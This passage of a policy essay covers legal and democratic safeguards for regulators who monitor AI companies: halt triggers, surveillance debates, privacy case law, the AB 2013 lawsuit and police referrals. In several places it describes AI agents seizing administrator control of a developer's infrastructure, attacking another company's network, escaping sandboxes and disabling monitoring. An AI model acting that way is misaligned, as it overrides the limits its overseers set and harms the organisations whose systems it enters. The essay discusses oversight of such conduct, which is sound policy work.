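Stock exchanges limit that freedom by fixing the trigger beforehand. American exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. Nobody had to decide during the panic whether the fall was serious enough to halt trading. Every trader stopped at once, and trading resumed on a schedule.

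A badly chosen trigger can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Many observers thought investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them. On 7 January the rule ended trading within half an hour of the market's opening, and the authorities suspended the rule the same day.

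AI has no single public number like a share index, so the triggers for stopping a system would have to be events. A company could commit to stop every run of a model with network access if an agent takes administrator control of the company's own infrastructure. It would resume only when a named person outside the team had recorded why it was safe. OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised administrator on 5 July, and the company restarted its tests two days later, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. Under this rule, someone would have had to explain the takeover in writing before the tests restarted.

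Such a rule moves the judgment to the people who define and measure the trigger. An engineer who knows that a certain log entry will stop everyone's work has a reason to classify the event as something else. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the supervisor keep the raw logs, check a sample of the company's decisions and publish every change to the counting method.

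## Keeping the monitors within the law and under democratic control

A supervisor who keeps a company's raw logs and can halt its models could abuse these powers, for instance by reading customers' conversations in the logs. People who fear a catastrophe may readily grant such powers, and others could use the same fear to argue for watching everyone.

### The argument for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless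 societies change greatly. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no institution reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Punishment would not deter them, and nobody could confiscate all the glass and metal. Even a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would miss eight. Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

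Bostrom does not say that anyone should build such a surveillance system now. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything provocative. In a discussion of the critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author accepts that Bostrom claims only that surveillance has a point in its favour, which other considerations might outweigh. But Bostrom says the case for surveillance grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true. Since nobody can estimate that probability reliably, the argument sets no clear limit on how much surveillance is enough.

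In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to treating distant risks as security threats. Governments have traditionally used the language of security to justify exceptional measures against a direct threat. Risks are uncertain and there are always more of them, so exceptional measures against them could become general and permanent. Hobson and Corry also ask who gets to speak for "humanity", because a few powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's.

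In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that repression can create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If total surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers in the example above, the police would miss 16 instead of eight. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but supporters of mass surveillance have to allow for the effect. Ćirković would instead map technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. AI would be difficult to map this way because its abilities often surprise its developers.

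### Where watching companies becomes watching people

Bostrom also mentions a much narrower option for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order. Supervising frontier AI developers is similar, since there are few of them, they chose a risky business, and they can afford lawyers. Much of what an inspector would check at these developers has nothing to do with their customers.

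The difference between monitoring AI and monitoring people shrinks when the monitor wants to know how people use a model, because the evidence is in their conversations with it. The difference disappears for models that anyone can download, since a state could find out how people use them only by watching those people. Lowering a compute threshold has a similar effect if it falls far enough for the law to cover individuals.

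AI also makes mass surveillance cheaper. In tests described in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. It treated designing infrastructure, profiling individuals and writing monitoring code as routine technical work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that AI could also protect privacy if AI systems did the monitoring and their memories were wiped afterwards. This would prevent officers from gossiping about what they see, but a government could still tell the monitors to look for its critics.

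### Privacy under European law

The European Court of Human Rights allows secret surveillance but requires safeguards. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that intelligence agencies may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain's system breached the right to private life. A minister, not an independent body, had approved the warrants. The warrant applications did not specify the kinds of search terms to be used, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. A law that let a minister approve searches of everyone's chatbot conversations would have the same faults. In *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), the court also ruled against a law that made messaging services store all their users' messages and help the security services decrypt them.

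Companies also have some protection. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), inspectors looking for illegal agreements between construction companies seized documents without a judge's approval. The court held that the right to respect for the home can cover business premises, and that France had violated it. States may still interfere more with an office than with a home, so inspectors of AI companies could have wide powers if a statute defined them and a judge could check their use.

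### Searches under the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses too. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of wrongdoing, by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

The case closest to a demand for AI records is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Police could inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, and an owner who refused could be arrested. The Supreme Court struck this rule down because owners had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before complying. The Court has allowed inspections under looser rules in closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running junkyards. A legislature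 should therefore assume that an AI company may challenge a demand before complying, except in an emergency, but it can require the company to preserve the records in the meantime.

Customers also have privacy rights. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. Chatbot conversations can reveal at least as much about a person, so the same reasoning may well protect them, even though a company holds the records.

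### The lawsuit over California's disclosure law

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient when a law requires sellers to give customers plain facts. Such a law usually has to be only reasonably related to the state's purpose. For other commercial speech, the state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech, and they uphold few laws under that test.

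Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 to block California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains personal information and when they collected it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law. He thought it probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help customers compare products. According to an extract from the ruling published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he applied the intermediate free speech test rather than the lenient one because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient test outside misleading advertising. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough to block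 the law before trial.

xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling in the company's favour could also endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Such a ruling looks less likely since the hearing on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are complying with AB 2013. This suggests that the burden on companies is manageable, but the law could still be unconstitutional.

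Legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to disclose facts instead of opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation. A duty to publish an account of how a company assesses catastrophic risk is easier to challenge in court than a duty to list its datasets, because the account is closer to an opinion. A confidential report to the state may be easier to defend than a public statement, but voters cannot read it.

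### Trade secrets

A company can permanently lose a valuable secret if an official publishes it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that safety data on pesticides could be property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data Monsanto had submitted when the law did not guarantee confidentiality. An AI law should therefore specify, before companies hand anything over, what officials will keep secret and what they may publish.

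A company that claims trade secrecy also has to say what the secret is. The judge in xAI's case accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a reporting form that would avoid much of this conflict. Companies would give officials the evidence of a dangerous ability and describe the state of their security, without having to disclose trade secrets.

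### When a company reports a customer to the police

AI companies already monitor their users. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its systems flag conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that human reviewers may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

Two months earlier, in June, the company had banned the account of a user in Canada over violent content. Staff considered telling the police but decided the case did not show a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian ministers demanded changes and threatened to legislate. OpenAI promised to set up direct contact with the Canadian police and to refer more cases, including some in which the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time.

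A lower threshold may save lives, but it also sends more innocent people's conversations to the police. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, 20 of them are planning an attack, and the company refers one user in 10,000. The police would receive 10,000 names, at most 20 of them dangerous. Some of the rest would be novelists or people describing violent thoughts to get help, and other users might stop asking for help if they heard about the referrals.

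American law lets a company give a customer's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but does not require them to search for it. If a statute ordered companies to scan every conversation for signs of violence, courts could treat the companies as agents of the state. The Fourth Amendment would then apply to the scanning, and prosecutors might be unable to use the evidence it produced.

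A narrower statute could set the threshold for referrals, require a trained person to read each conversation before it is referred, and make companies publish how many users they refer. The police would report how many referrals involved a real threat and delete the others. The company would tell the user afterwards unless a judge agreed to a delay. These rules should be kept out of the reporting system for agents that escape control, because dangerous customers and misaligned agents require different evidence and different officials.

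### How oversight goes wrong

Regulators can come to serve the industry they supervise, even without bribes. Economists call this regulatory capture. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators depend on companies' expertise in the same way. Mehta would let laboratory staff join the groups that handle risk reports, but only in rotation and with rules on when they must step aside. He wants the group on loss of control to be independent of any company whose report it reads.

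Companies also try to influence who gets elected. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards. Strict rules can also benefit a large company if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Legislators should therefore check who gains from each clause, whichever side supports it.

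Officials can also use their powers to reward friends and punish critics. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. A regulator with access to every company's logs would have many more ways to find fault with a company it disliked.

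Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism. A secret court later accepted that this power covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the government did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that it did. An oversight board then found no case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

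The power also outlasted the emergency. Congress had set it to expire at the end of 2005 but kept renewing it until 2020. France put several emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017, as the state of emergency it had declared after the 2015 Paris attacks ended. Powers to monitor AI could last even longer, because the danger has no clear end date.

### Safeguards and their weak points

A monitoring law should start by listing the purposes for which officials may use the records and barring them from passing the records to, for example, the tax or immigration authorities. "AI safety" is too broad a purpose, because almost any request would fit it.

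Officials should collect only the data they need to answer their question and delete it on a fixed date. This also limits how much thieves could steal from the regulator.

Court review works only if the judge hears more than one side. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret US court for intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. Its defenders point out that the government often changed applications before the final decision. Still, the judges normally heard only from the government. In 2015, Congress provided for outside lawyers to argue in important cases.

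Reports to parliament should contain numbers that someone can check, such as how many demands the regulator made and how many people's data it saw. Clapper's answer shows why a committee also needs staff who can inspect the files directly.

An expiry date forces legislators to vote on whether to renew a power, but they may not examine it seriously. Congress renewed the phone records power several times while most Americans did not know how the government was using it. When the power was due to expire again in 2015, two years after the leaks, Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiry date is therefore most useful if an independent review is published several months before it.

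Cooling-off periods stop staff from going straight to the companies they supervised. For a year after leaving, a senior bank examiner in the United States may not take paid work from a bank she examined. A similar rule would suit AI monitors, but a ban on all jobs in the industry would keep good engineers out of government. The state could pay staff during the wait.

Public participation usually means publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Companies can afford to write more comments than anyone else, so a regulator should also seek out the customers, employees and civil liberties groups that the rule affects.

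### Whether citizens should decide what gets built

These safeguards control how officials use their powers, but companies still decide what to build. In *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence*, a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Deborah Bergamini (2020) saw dangers to democracy in both state and corporate control of AI. She argued that companies' voluntary principles do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight.

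Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, distinguishes a weak form of democratic control from a strong one. The weak form requires the state's own use of AI to be public, follow valid laws, and answer to an authority independent of the executive. He takes the last idea from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary who wanted a separate branch of government to supervise the others. A regulator that used AI to read companies' logs would have to meet these conditions.

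Under the strong form, citizens would control all AI that matters to their common life, and could decide that some of it should not exist. He complains that existing rules mostly address how to make a system fair or transparent, and seldom whether to use one at all in areas such as child protection. He reasons that people affected by an activity should have a say in it. He would use citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and make recommendations.

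One objection to democratic control is that the public knows too little. Ireland's assembly on abortion shows that this need not rule it out. The assembly's 99 randomly chosen citizens heard from experts and campaigners in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a change to the constitution, which voters approved in a 2018 referendum. Another objection is that companies own their systems. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that many of these systems also depend on public subsidies, open-source software and data from other people. That supports a public claim to regulate them, though not necessarily to forbid them. He also admits that it is hard to say who is affected. A model trained in California may affect people in Kenya, who have no vote there.

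The strong claim is most convincing for questions that experts cannot settle. Engineers can measure how often an agent escapes a sandbox, but they have no special authority to decide how great a risk of catastrophe everyone else should accept. An assembly could recommend a limit on that risk and the legislature could vote on it, while specialists handle the measurements. Asking citizens to approve every training run would waste their time and probably let whoever wrote the briefing papers make the decision.

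### A regulator's access to agent records

Suppose a legislature wants to let a regulator demand the activity records of AI agents. The table applies each safeguard to that power.

| Safeguard | Rule | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only to investigate an agent that entered an outside system without permission, took over the developer's infrastructure or disabled monitoring | Other agencies start asking for the records |
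| Minimal data | Commands and network traffic first, with customers' text removed, and deletion after a year unless a case is open | Staff routinely ask for everything |
| Court review | The company can object before handing over records, and a judge must approve access to customers' text | Judges approve every request unchanged |
| Reports to parliament | Yearly counts of demands, customers affected and faults found | The counts arrive late or omit whole categories |
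| Expiry | Four years, with an independent review six months before | Renewal without a debate |
| Cooling-off | One year before joining a company the official investigated | Investigators negotiate jobs during a case |
| Public participation | Consultation on the draft rules and on each renewal | Nearly all the changes come from companies |

The limits greatly affect how much officials see. If a company logs a million runs a day and keeps the logs for 90 days, officials with the power to inspect "all relevant records" could see as many as 90 million. If they requested only the runs that contacted one server over two days, they might receive 3,000. If they read the commands in those runs first and then opened the full text of 100, they would have read in full about one in 900,000 of the company's logged runs.

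In the July case, the regulator could have demanded the agents' records as soon as OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised administrator on 5 July. The agents were taking an internal test, so their records should have contained little or nothing from customers, and searching them would have barely intruded on anyone's privacy. But the log of an agent that works for a law firm may include clients' confidential files. The regulator could see at once that such an agent had entered another company's network, but would need a judge's permission to read what the lawyer had asked it to do.

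An emergency exception could let the regulator see the commands and network traffic immediately while an attack is under way. A judge would review the regulator's demand within two days, and the regulator would have to delete the records if the judge found no emergency. Without that review, officials would have a reason to call every investigation an emergency.
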